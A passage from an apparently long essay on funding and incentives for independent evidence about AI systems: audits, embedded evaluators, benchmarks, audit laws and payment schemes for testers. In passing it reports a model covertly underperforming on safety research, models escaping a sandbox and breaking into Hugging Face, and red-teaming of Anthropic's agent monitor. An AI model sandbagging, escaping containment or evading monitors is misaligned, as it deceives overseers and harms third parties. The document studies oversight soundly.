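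A backlog might shrink by itself if the tools eventually found most of the faults. Stenberg suggests checking for this by tracking the age of newly reported vulnerabilities, which should fall as fewer old ones remain. In curl, their average age had not begun to fall when he checked in spring 2026. In AI oversight the backlog may never clear, because developers release new models every few months and some reports would be out of date before anyone read them.

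### Backlogs in science

Scientists describe a similar shift. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question AI agents raise for science funders.

A growing backlog of untested ideas wouldn't necessarily mean that scientists test less. A laboratory that used to think of 10 hypotheses a year and test 8 might now think of 30 and test 12. Its backlog would grow by 18 ideas a year instead of 2, but it would also run 50% more tests.

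arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, is short of checking capacity too. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latter led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, about one for every four or five papers. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month while it improves its moderation tools.

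Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the amount of science entering the record depend on volunteers' spare time, when AI now lets some researchers get from a question to a result in days. Careful laboratories and careless authors do get the same quota. But rejected papers count towards it, so each rejected submission uses up half of a month's quota. This gives authors a reason to check their work before submitting it, which the people who sent false reports to curl never had.

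The limit is per person, so the total can still grow if more people submit. Submission counts are also a weak measure of new knowledge, because moderators screen papers without verifying their results.

### Using AI to check reports

AI can also take over some of the checking. HackerOne now offers customers AI tools that test whether a reported flaw is real. HackerOne's *Patch the Planet* describes an initiative with OpenAI in which researchers investigate possible flaws in open-source software, confirm the ones that matter and help fix them, so that maintainers have less to do.

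Judging whether a reported problem is a vulnerability is still hard. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, with reproducers and often a suggested fix. After several days' work, the maintainers agreed that 41 were real problems but classed only 5 of those as vulnerabilities. Three others were not problems, and the last report was backwards, since its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

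Thus 91% of the problems the scanner reported were real, but only 11% were security risks. The 11% would have been higher a few months earlier, before the project became stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg describes the problems as more theoretical than those that users report after something has gone wrong. A reproducer can prove that a flaw exists, but someone who knows how people use the software still has to judge how much it matters.

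Overseers would have to make similar judgments about AI systems. If an AI tester finds 45 prompts that make a chatbot break its developer's rules, the transcripts prove that the chatbot broke the rules, but they don't show how many ordinary users would write such prompts or what harm the answers could do.

Language models also tend to rate their own output more highly when they judge written work, so an AI system that reviews reports might rank fluent machine-written ones above a better report from a human tester.

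An AI investigator may also do worse on some subjects than on others. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found that one of the company's models did weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### What AI can investigate by itself

AI investigates best when it can reach the evidence and a simple test can confirm the result. Code that anyone can download meets both conditions. So does a public chatbot, because an AI tester can send it thousands of questions and repeat any that produce a bad answer. Many questions in AI oversight fail one or both conditions, as the table suggests. The table is a judgment based on the cases above, since no study has sorted oversight tasks this way.

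| Question | What AI can do alone | What else an overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can users make a public chatbot give dangerous advice? | Run and repeat the tests | Someone to judge how serious the answers are |
| Has a company changed its published safety claims? | Compare old and new versions | An explanation from the company |
| How capable is a model without its safeguards? | Run most of the tests | Permission from the developer |
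| Did staff warn about a danger before launch? | Search any documents it receives | Staff who are willing to talk, and protection for them |
| Did a company withhold bad test results? | Look for gaps in the records | Legal power to demand complete records |

Better AI doesn't remove the obstacles in the last three rows. An employee who fears dismissal may refuse to talk to even a good AI interviewer, just as they might refuse a human. AI that can hack doesn't solve the problem of access either, because breaking into a developer's network without permission is a crime. A company that hands over only some of its records can mislead an AI system as easily as a person.

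AI therefore reduces the cost of some investigations much more than others. Suppose an audit costs $200,000, half for running tests and half for negotiating access, interviewing staff and obtaining records. If AI cuts the cost of testing by 90%, the audit costs $110,000. An inquiry into whether managers ignored a warning might also have cost $200,000, but if only a tenth of that went to tests, the same cut reduces its cost only to $182,000. A funder with $1 million could previously pay for five audits or five inquiries. It can now pay for nine audits but still only five inquiries, so if it judges its success by the number of reports it publishes, it will probably choose the audits.

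## Who pays for evidence about AI systems, and which payments depend on readers

Developers run most of the evaluations they cite when they release a new AI model. They describe these evaluations in a *system card*, a document on what the model can do and what risks it poses. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations, and other organizations ran about 166, or just over two per card.

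The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some get money from developers whose models they help to test. Much of the funding comes from a small group of foundations, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than chance would explain, according to the paper. If one of these funders changes its priorities, several evaluators could lose income in the same year.

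The paper covers only what developers chose to cite and what evaluators and funders disclosed, so it may omit evaluators that work without developers' cooperation.

Developers leave the evaluation of some social impacts largely to others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 outside sources, on subjects such as bias, privacy, labour and environmental costs. The developers' coverage was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas, including environmental impact, it had become sparser. If outsiders stopped evaluating these impacts, even a perfect summary of developers' reports would not supply the missing evidence.

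Organizations rarely repeat each other's tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

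A difference between two organizations' results doesn't always mean that one made a mistake, because they may have set up the same test differently. Readers often can't tell whether a mistake or the setup explains the difference, since 96.5% of the results lack at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Published benchmark results also contain very little duplication, and a second test often gives a different answer. This weakens one argument for welcoming some crowding out, which is that a shared summary could spare twenty banks from running the same test.

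### What outside evaluators can see

More money doesn't help evaluators who don't have access to the evidence. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They described level 1 as the peak of practice in January 2026. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. It gives auditors more non-public information and lets them examine the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

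Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that developers largely control which tests take place, who runs them, who pays and what the public learns. If a developer invites an evaluator without paying, the evaluator has little incentive to do the work, and the developer may still limit what it can publish. If the developer pays, that creates a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues also cite reports that developers withheld details about their models and gave evaluators very little time.

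Even a public auditor can lack access to the data it needs. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system built by FAST Enterprises, an outside company, and depended on that company for data about the system. According to a 2026 study that Kalkar and colleagues cite, the agency failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely data, which delayed later audits. The auditor had a mandate and a budget, so neither free riding nor a shortage of readers explains why it lacked adequate data.

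Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. During internal testing at OpenAI in 2026, models escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo Research has a commercial interest in the argument because it has been preparing to offer the deeper testing it recommends, but the order of events supports the argument.

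### Evaluators inside the companies

In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. In March 2026 one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

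That summer METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too little capacity to check such a large incident by hand, so they depended on AI aggregation themselves, giving much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

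In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators continuously, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them employee-like access too. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six evaluators equipment and workspace. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less access than Altman promised.

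The companies and the evaluators also disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because few evaluators are qualified, this rule could leave some developers without an experienced team and make companies harder to compare.

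The first large report under these arrangements was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend this condition, and also recommend giving developers only a narrow right to redact.

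METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An outsider working only from the public risk report could have questioned Anthropic's judgment, but with much less evidence.

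Redaction can also make an AI summary a closer substitute for the public report. People open an original report partly to see the evidence behind its conclusions, so they have less reason to read it if most of the best evidence is missing. METR may therefore lose more readers than it would with a full report, but its access to Anthropic doesn't depend on those readers. The greater danger is that a summary fails to mention the redactions and presents METR's conclusions as if anyone could check them.

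AI summaries might also give auditors more access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarize or analyse information too sensitive for a company to hand over directly. An auditor might then learn, without reading staff messages, how often they raised a certain concern. The auditor would gain evidence that the company would otherwise have withheld, but would need some way to check that the system had searched every relevant message.

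### Whether embedded evaluators are independent

METR's critics doubt that closer access makes it a better check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

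Evaluators can depend on AI developers for access as well as money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. That rule excludes one obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator with no shares still needs the developer's permission to evaluate its systems again. METR reports that AI companies have given it access and tokens, meaning use of their models, for evaluations and research. This help makes investigations cheaper, and losing it would hurt even an evaluator that had never accepted a fee.

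Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly, fearing that embedded evaluators will mainly answer questions that matter to developers, especially about catastrophic risks, while the organizations that use AI learn little about its effects on their own staff and customers. A report on Anthropic's internal agents, however independent, is of little help to a hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot misreads patients' records.

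### What each producer gets in return

No study has measured how AI summaries affect the people who gather evidence about AI systems. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from the economic models and from what happened in markets, news and software security.

| Who gathers the evidence | What keeps them going | Likely effect of AI summaries on that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | Salaries, the need to launch a working product | Little or none |
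| Auditors on contract | Fees | None on a fee already agreed, but clients may commission fewer repeat audits |
| Government institutes | Public budgets, a mandate, influence on policy | Higher if the summary names them, since more officials hear of their work |
| Grant-funded evaluators | Grants, mission, access to developers | Higher with credit, lower without it |
| Benchmark makers | Citations, grants, licence fees, influence | Higher if more people rely on the scores, lower if free rankings replace paid access |
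| Academics | Publications, citations, jobs | Lower if readers see the finding but not the authors |
| Bug hunters | Bounties, publicity | Little on bounties, since a company pays before anyone summarizes the finding |
| Whistleblowers | The wish to stop wrongdoing | Higher, because more people learn of the problem |
| News outlets and testers that sell subscriptions | Advertising, subscriptions | Lower |

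Subscription and advertising income are the only rewards in the table that fall directly when readers stay away. Producers who rely on other rewards can also lose income, but only if a client, funder or employer changes a decision.

Contracted auditors have some protection because their findings apply to a particular version and use of a system. Kalkar and colleagues point out that one model might screen job applicants at one company and draft emails at another, and only the screening may need an outside evaluation. A company can't learn how the model treats its own applicants from a summary of another employer's audit. Laws that require regular audits protect fees further, because a client can't submit an AI summary in place of the audit.

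For grant-funded evaluators, funders' decisions can matter far more than the size of the audience. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research had revenue of $10 million in 2023 but only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million and drew on its assets to keep working. These figures may exaggerate the change, since a nonprofit can record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. Still, an evaluator with income this uneven is more vulnerable to missing out on a grant than to low website traffic.

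Readers could still affect such an evaluator's income, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it receives $1.6 million a year in grants, $300,000 in fees and $100,000 from subscriptions. If it loses 40% of its subscribers to AI summaries, its income falls by $40,000, or 2%. If its funders then notice that fewer people visit its website and cut their grants by 10%, it loses another $160,000. This indirect loss is four times the direct one, and the funders could avoid it by counting how often officials use the findings instead of how many people visit the website.

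Developers can also affect an evaluator's reputation. *The AI Eval Political Economy* points out that developers can draw attention to findings by choosing whom to give access and what to feature in their system cards. An AI system that answers questions from system cards will draw attention to the same findings. Evaluators whose critical reports were never cited by developers may gain the most from AI systems that search more widely.

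Credit matters to academics for a similar reason. A university may promote researchers for their citations, but it can't count AI answers that repeat their findings without naming them. Academics still need to publish, so they will probably keep testing AI systems, but they may choose questions that earn citations more reliably.

Whistleblowers differ from everyone else in the table because publicity can both reward and endanger them. A summary that spreads a warning about a hidden safety problem may help get the problem fixed. But an AI system can help an employer work out who spoke by combining small details from several news articles, such as a team's size and the date of a meeting. Employees who expect this may keep quiet, leaving overseers without evidence that no outside test could replace.

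AI developers will keep testing their own systems because they need working products. But they may publish less of what they find, just as US managers published fewer of their forecasts after ChatGPT's launch.

### Benchmarks wear out

Even a benchmark that nobody copies loses its value as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark score as a noisy signal of how good a model really is:

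score = true quality + bias + noise / B

*B* is the benchmark's validity, its power to tell the best models apart. Bias covers predictable errors, such as a high score from a model that saw the questions during training. If the noise has variance σ², the benchmark adds σ²/B² to the variance of the score, so halving *B* quadruples this amount.

Each question contributes to *B* according to its weight, its difficulty θ, the ability *c* of the best models, and its exposure *z*, which is 0 for a secret question and 1 for one that developers or their models fully know in advance:

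contribution = weight × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

The function φ is highest when the question is about as difficult as the best models can manage. A question that all the leading models get right, or all get wrong, doesn't help to rank them.

Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy questions, 30 medium ones and 10 hard ones. All are secret, and each has a weight of 1. A question counts as 1 when its difficulty matches the best models' ability, 0.4 when it is one level away and 0.1 when it is two levels away.

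| Ability of the best models | Validity (B) | Share of B from the 10 hard questions | Variance from noise, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy level | 73 | 1% | 1 |
| Medium level | 58 | 7% | 1.6 |
| Hard level | 28 | 36% | 6.8 |
| Hard level, hard questions half exposed | 23 | 22% | 10.1 |

In the first three rows, the benchmark hasn't changed, but its scores have become a much noisier guide to which model is better. Esposito and Zhang give the example of SuperGLUE, a language test on which models surpassed human performance within 18 months. Zero Energy is becoming less useful in the same way, since its success rate no longer distinguishes GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra.

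Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing worn-out questions gets more expensive because only a few experts can write questions that the best models can't answer. They support this with pay data on more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who train and evaluate AI. On average, these professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

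The data come from micro1, a platform that supplies this kind of labour and so benefits if customers believe it is scarce. They measure what companies pay for difficult work, not whether that work produced better benchmarks. AI systems may eventually write and check hard questions themselves, which would lower the cost, but a developer's own model would be a poor choice to write that developer's safety test.

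### Why benchmark makers spend too little

The maker of a benchmark pays for new questions, while regulators, customers and competing developers all benefit from better scores. In the model, *I* is what the maker invests, *V(B)* is the value of a valid benchmark to everyone and *C(I)* is the cost. Society does best with the investment that maximizes V(B) − C(I). A private maker instead maximizes

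α × V(B) − C(I)

where α is appropriability, the share of the value that the maker collects. Whenever α is less than 1, the maker stops investing too early.

Suppose the benchmark's value is 40 × √I, where both the value and the investment I are in thousands of dollars. The best investment for society is $400,000, but a maker that collects half the value invests only $100,000. If free AI summaries reduce its share to 40%, because customers no longer pay for detailed results, it invests $64,000. A one-fifth drop in the maker's share therefore reduces its investment by more than a third.

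Summaries may also bring the benchmark new users. If they raise its value to everyone by half while the maker's share falls to 40%, the maker invests $144,000, more than before AI. But the best investment for society rises to $900,000, so the maker falls further short of it. Whether summaries help or harm a benchmark therefore depends on how much of the extra value reaches the people who maintain it.

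The model also distinguishes between publishing a benchmark's live questions and publishing its procedures, such as who wrote the questions and how the maker checks for leaks. Publishing the questions lets others check them, but also exposes them to developers and AI models. Publishing the procedures makes the maker more accountable without revealing the questions. An AI summary could therefore help a benchmark by explaining its procedures, but could speed up its decline by repeating its questions.

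Keeping a benchmark's questions private doesn't always make it a better measure. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of six developers and 51 groups of customers, with an evaluator, a regulator, funders and the media. When the questions were private, scores matched customers' satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks but less closely on a few. In the simulation, a benchmark with private questions can still mislead because it rewards skills that customers don't need. Dave and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, not as a measurement of real markets.

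### Is access a bigger obstacle than aggregation?

Access is the greater obstacle today to gathering evidence inside AI companies. METR's tester needed only three weeks at Anthropic, which costs little compared with a typical audit, so a lack of permission, rather than of money or readers, probably kept outsiders from finding those vulnerabilities earlier. Protecting evaluators from AI summaries would not have given them that permission.

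Most of evaluators' income also comes from people who aren't paying to read their work, and developers restricted access and publication long before AI summaries became cheap. On this view, a funder worried about oversight should spend its next dollar on better access, legal protection and independence rather than on winning back visitors to evaluators' websites.

The opposing view is that funders and officials may become satisfied with summaries. Suppose a foundation asks an AI system whether outsiders have tested leading models for deception, and gets a page describing a dozen results. Several may come from developers, others may concern old models or worn-out benchmarks, and most will have only one source. The foundation could reasonably conclude that the subject already has plenty of funding. Nobody has documented a funder doing this, so it remains a prediction.

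The supply of new evidence can shrink even if a funder doesn't cut its budget. If the cost of a test that can still challenge the best models rises by 25% a year, a fixed budget buys about half as many such tests after three years. Meanwhile, AI systems have more and more old results to summarize, so the funder's briefings may become longer and more impressive even as it gets fewer useful new tests.

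Access is a smaller problem for chatbots and other public products. Free summaries could discourage a firm that sells tests of these products, or a company that would otherwise run its own, from testing them, even if every developer opened its offices to evaluators.

Aggregation could also make it harder for evaluators to get access. Kalkar and colleagues describe the September commitments as a response to growing public and political pressure. Officials who receive confident summaries of what developers have published may see less reason to press for more, and developers would then have less reason to let evaluators in. A summary that prominently mentions how much evidence Anthropic redacted might instead lead officials to ask for the full report.

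## Ways to reward first-hand evidence

Evaluators may lack income, access, independence or credit, and a remedy for one of these problems may not solve the others. The table lists the main remedies and the problems each one addresses.

| Why evidence is missing | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Clients settle for a summary and skip the audit | Laws that require audits |
| Developers choose and pay their own auditors | A shared fund that assigns and pays auditors |
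| Only employees know about a problem | Protection and rewards for whistleblowers |
| Funders can't tell careful testing from copying | Spot checks, payment for new evidence |
| False or excessive reports use up checking capacity | Deposits, reputation rules, paid checking |
| Buyers can't judge a finding before they see it | AI agents that inspect findings before buying |
| AI answers replace visits to the source | Licences, credit, opt-outs, embargoes |
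| Good AI advice discourages people from testing | Deliberately less accurate AI advice |

### Laws on independent audits

SB 813, which California's governor signed on September 9, 2026, lets developers choose whether to hire independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them.

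A developer might still want an audit because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the law makes the audit relevant but not conclusive evidence. Connecticut's pilot program for up to five IVOs offers verified companies similar help in court, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A summary of other companies' audits would not give a developer this benefit.

Illinois directly creates demand for first-hand evidence by requiring some AI developers to have an independent audit every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that this requirement goes further than the California and New York safety laws. The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, and the audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train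 models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The auditor can see unredacted records, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, after redacting trade secrets and details that could endanger security. The state authorities also receive a redacted copy.

An Illinois audit checks whether the developer obeys the law and follows its own published safety framework. The auditor gathers first-hand evidence by inspecting the company's records, but the act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. A developer could pass even if its model has a dangerous fault that the framework doesn't mention.

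The act also makes AI aggregation easier by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. The fine for skipping the audit is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, and a thorough audit could cost more than the fine. Fear of bad publicity may therefore do more than the fine to motivate companies to get the audit.

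The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require the very largest AI developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on July 23, 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced in October. According to BillTrack50, the bill would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers. If it overrode the Illinois requirement, the largest developers would face twice as many assessments, while those below the federal threshold might face none.

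Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the federal bill would create a market for verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Freedman heads Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. The argument is plausible, because a firm that knows clients will have to buy audits can train staff years ahead. But those clients may look for the cheapest audit that satisfies the law, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation could shrink to a checklist.

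### Separating the payer from the auditor

Both state laws let the developer choose and pay its auditor. They forbid payments that depend on the result, but an auditor may still be lenient with a developer to win next year's contract. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

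Shopping around for an auditor can produce a misleading result even if every auditor is honest. If an unsafe developer has a 20% chance of passing any one audit by mistake, privately trying four auditors and using only the most favourable result raises its chance of a pass to 59%. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois requirement begins. This is sensible preparation, but a developer could also learn from it which auditor is likely to pass it.

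*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund that would choose and pay auditors, so that developers don't hire their own. Each leading AI company would pay in about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company. Five companies paying $30 million each would raise $150 million a year, enough for 750 audits at $200,000 each.

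Koivula and Tlaie want an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to start the fund. If contributions are voluntary, companies can free-ride, because public trust in AI also benefits those that don't contribute. A company could also threaten to leave after a critical report. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose compulsory fees, like those that US drug companies pay towards government review of their products.

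Under the proposed design, companies could object to an assigned evaluator over a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but they couldn't choose a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. If a company withheld records, the evaluator could report insufficient evidence, so the company couldn't pass by keeping them secret. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, which few organizations do now.

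A fund of this kind protects evaluators' pay from AI summaries, because the fund's income doesn't depend on readers. But it gives one administrator a lot of influence over what evaluators study. If the administrator overlooks a danger, no one else may pay evaluators to look for it. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside some money for new evaluators and new methods, though the same administrator would presumably control that too.

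### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best evidence for separating payer from auditor comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. For about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

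Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Plants audited under the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was due to incentives, not just the auditors' honesty or skill.

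Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A fund that copied the central payment but not the repeat measurements might achieve much less.

AI audits are also harder to repeat. Two technicians can measure the same chimney and compare their readings with a legal limit, but two teams may set up the same AI test differently. A fund could require auditors to save their exact setup so that a second team could rerun the test. This would catch an auditor who invented a result, but not one who chose too easy a test.

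### Rewards for insiders

An employee may know, without investigating, that managers ignored a warning, which an auditor may never learn. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

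Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of what it recovers, usually 15% to 30%. These rewards matter most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% in industries where such rewards were rarely available. Healthcare differs from those industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

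Illinois law protects some employees of AI developers who disclose violations but, as Levi and colleagues describe it, doesn't pay them for doing so. Developers may not retaliate against covered employees, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who happens to find evidence of a violation might not be protected.

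A share of the fines would be a modest reward. An employee who received 15% to 30% of a first fine of $1 million would get $150,000 to $300,000, which might not make up for a year without work in a well-paid industry. Many safety problems break no law, so there would be no fine to share. A public fund could instead pay for any disclosure that led to an important correction, but someone would have to judge which corrections were important.

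### Paying testers to predict each other

A funder that pays for evidence needs to know whether people ran the tests or made up their answers, but checking every report is expensive. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes *peer prediction*, which avoids these checks by paying each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to have a fault or not, and each test gives the right answer 80% of the time. A tester who finds a fault should think it 80% likely that the fault is real. The chance that another tester also finds one is therefore

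0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

After a clean result, the chance is 0.32. The funder converts each report into the matching prediction and pays

$1,000 × (1 − error²)

The error is the gap between the prediction and the other tester's report, where a fault counts as 1 and no fault as 0. Each tester earns $898 if the two reports match and $538 if they differ. The table shows what a tester can expect to earn.

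| What the tester does | What the other tester does | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports honestly | Tests and reports honestly | $782 |
| Guesses without testing | Tests and reports honestly | $718 |
| Tests and reports the opposite | Tests and reports honestly | $653 |
| Copies an AI answer | Copies the same AI answer | $898 |

If others are honest, a person earns the most by being honest too, and a test is worth running if it costs less than about $65. The funder never has to find out whether the chatbot really has a fault.

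The last row of the table shows why cheap AI undermines this method. If everyone copies the same AI answer, their reports always match, so they earn more than honest testers without running a test, even if the answer is wrong. Testers could already coordinate on an obvious guess, but a chatbot gives them a detailed shared answer to almost any question.

Spot checks can restore the incentive. Suppose the AI answer is right 60% of the time, a test costs $50, and a trusted inspector examines 10% of the chatbots and finds the truth. The funder pays a flat fee for unchecked reports and a bonus for each checked report that proves right. Testing raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points, so the bonus has to satisfy

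0.10 × 0.20 × bonus > $50

Any bonus above $2,500 is enough. If the funder kept peer prediction for the unchecked reports, the bonus would have to exceed about $9,600, because an honest tester would lose money each time their result differed from the AI answer that everyone else copied. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved more generally that when people can coordinate on a shared signal that takes little effort to get, paying a flat fee and spot-checking some reports gives stronger incentives, with fewer checks, than many forms of peer prediction.

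Better AI makes even the simpler scheme expensive. If the AI answer is right 75% of the time, testing raises accuracy by only 5 percentage points, and the bonus has to rise above $10,000. The funder then pays mostly for reports that agree with the AI answer, which it could have had for free.

### Paying for new evidence

The funder could instead pay only for findings that correct the AI answer, so someone who copies that answer would earn nothing. Suppose the AI answer is wrong about 25 of 100 chatbots, and a tester whose own errors are unrelated to the AI's examines all 100 and catches 20 of these mistakes. At $50 per test, the work costs $5,000, so a reward of $250 per confirmed correction covers it.

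Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *The Market Is the Reward*, under the heading "pay for evidence, not text", that a reward should depend on what a report adds to existing evidence, and that reports from several copies of one AI agent should count as one source. In their simulated markets, traders bet on whether organizations would release certain datasets, and a sponsor paid an AI monitor to gather evidence. That evidence influenced both the prices and the decisions about who had won each bet.

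When the sponsor paid for each report, the monitor kept reporting the same facts. Wrongly settled bets rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated market, out of at most 60, and results got worse in 34 of 40 markets. The form of payment also affected who benefited from better AI. In six markets with Claude agents, when the sponsor paid for new evidence, traders represented by the stronger model earned 12.5 units more than those with the weaker one. When it paid per report, the gap was only 2.9, too small to distinguish from chance.

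The order of improvements also mattered in one comparison. Better information raised the market's overall score by 0.09 when the sponsor improved it first, but by 0.33 when the sponsor improved it last. Traders couldn't make much use of good evidence while trading was difficult. Similarly, a regulator that lacks the staff or authority to act on findings may gain little from paying for more of them.

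Chen and colleagues only simulated these markets, and did not compare them with a simple non-market way of combining evidence. New evidence is also harder to tell from repeated evidence outside a simulation, because two reports may describe the same fault in different words. A funder that paid only for new evidence would discourage useful repeat tests.

Paying for corrections also invites baseless ones. Someone who disputes all 100 AI answers without running a test will be right 25 times and collect $6,250. An honest tester who disputes only 35 answers, made up of 20 of the 25 mistakes and 15 correct answers that the tester misjudges, will collect $5,000. The funder would have to check every dispute.

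### Deposits, reputation and paid checking

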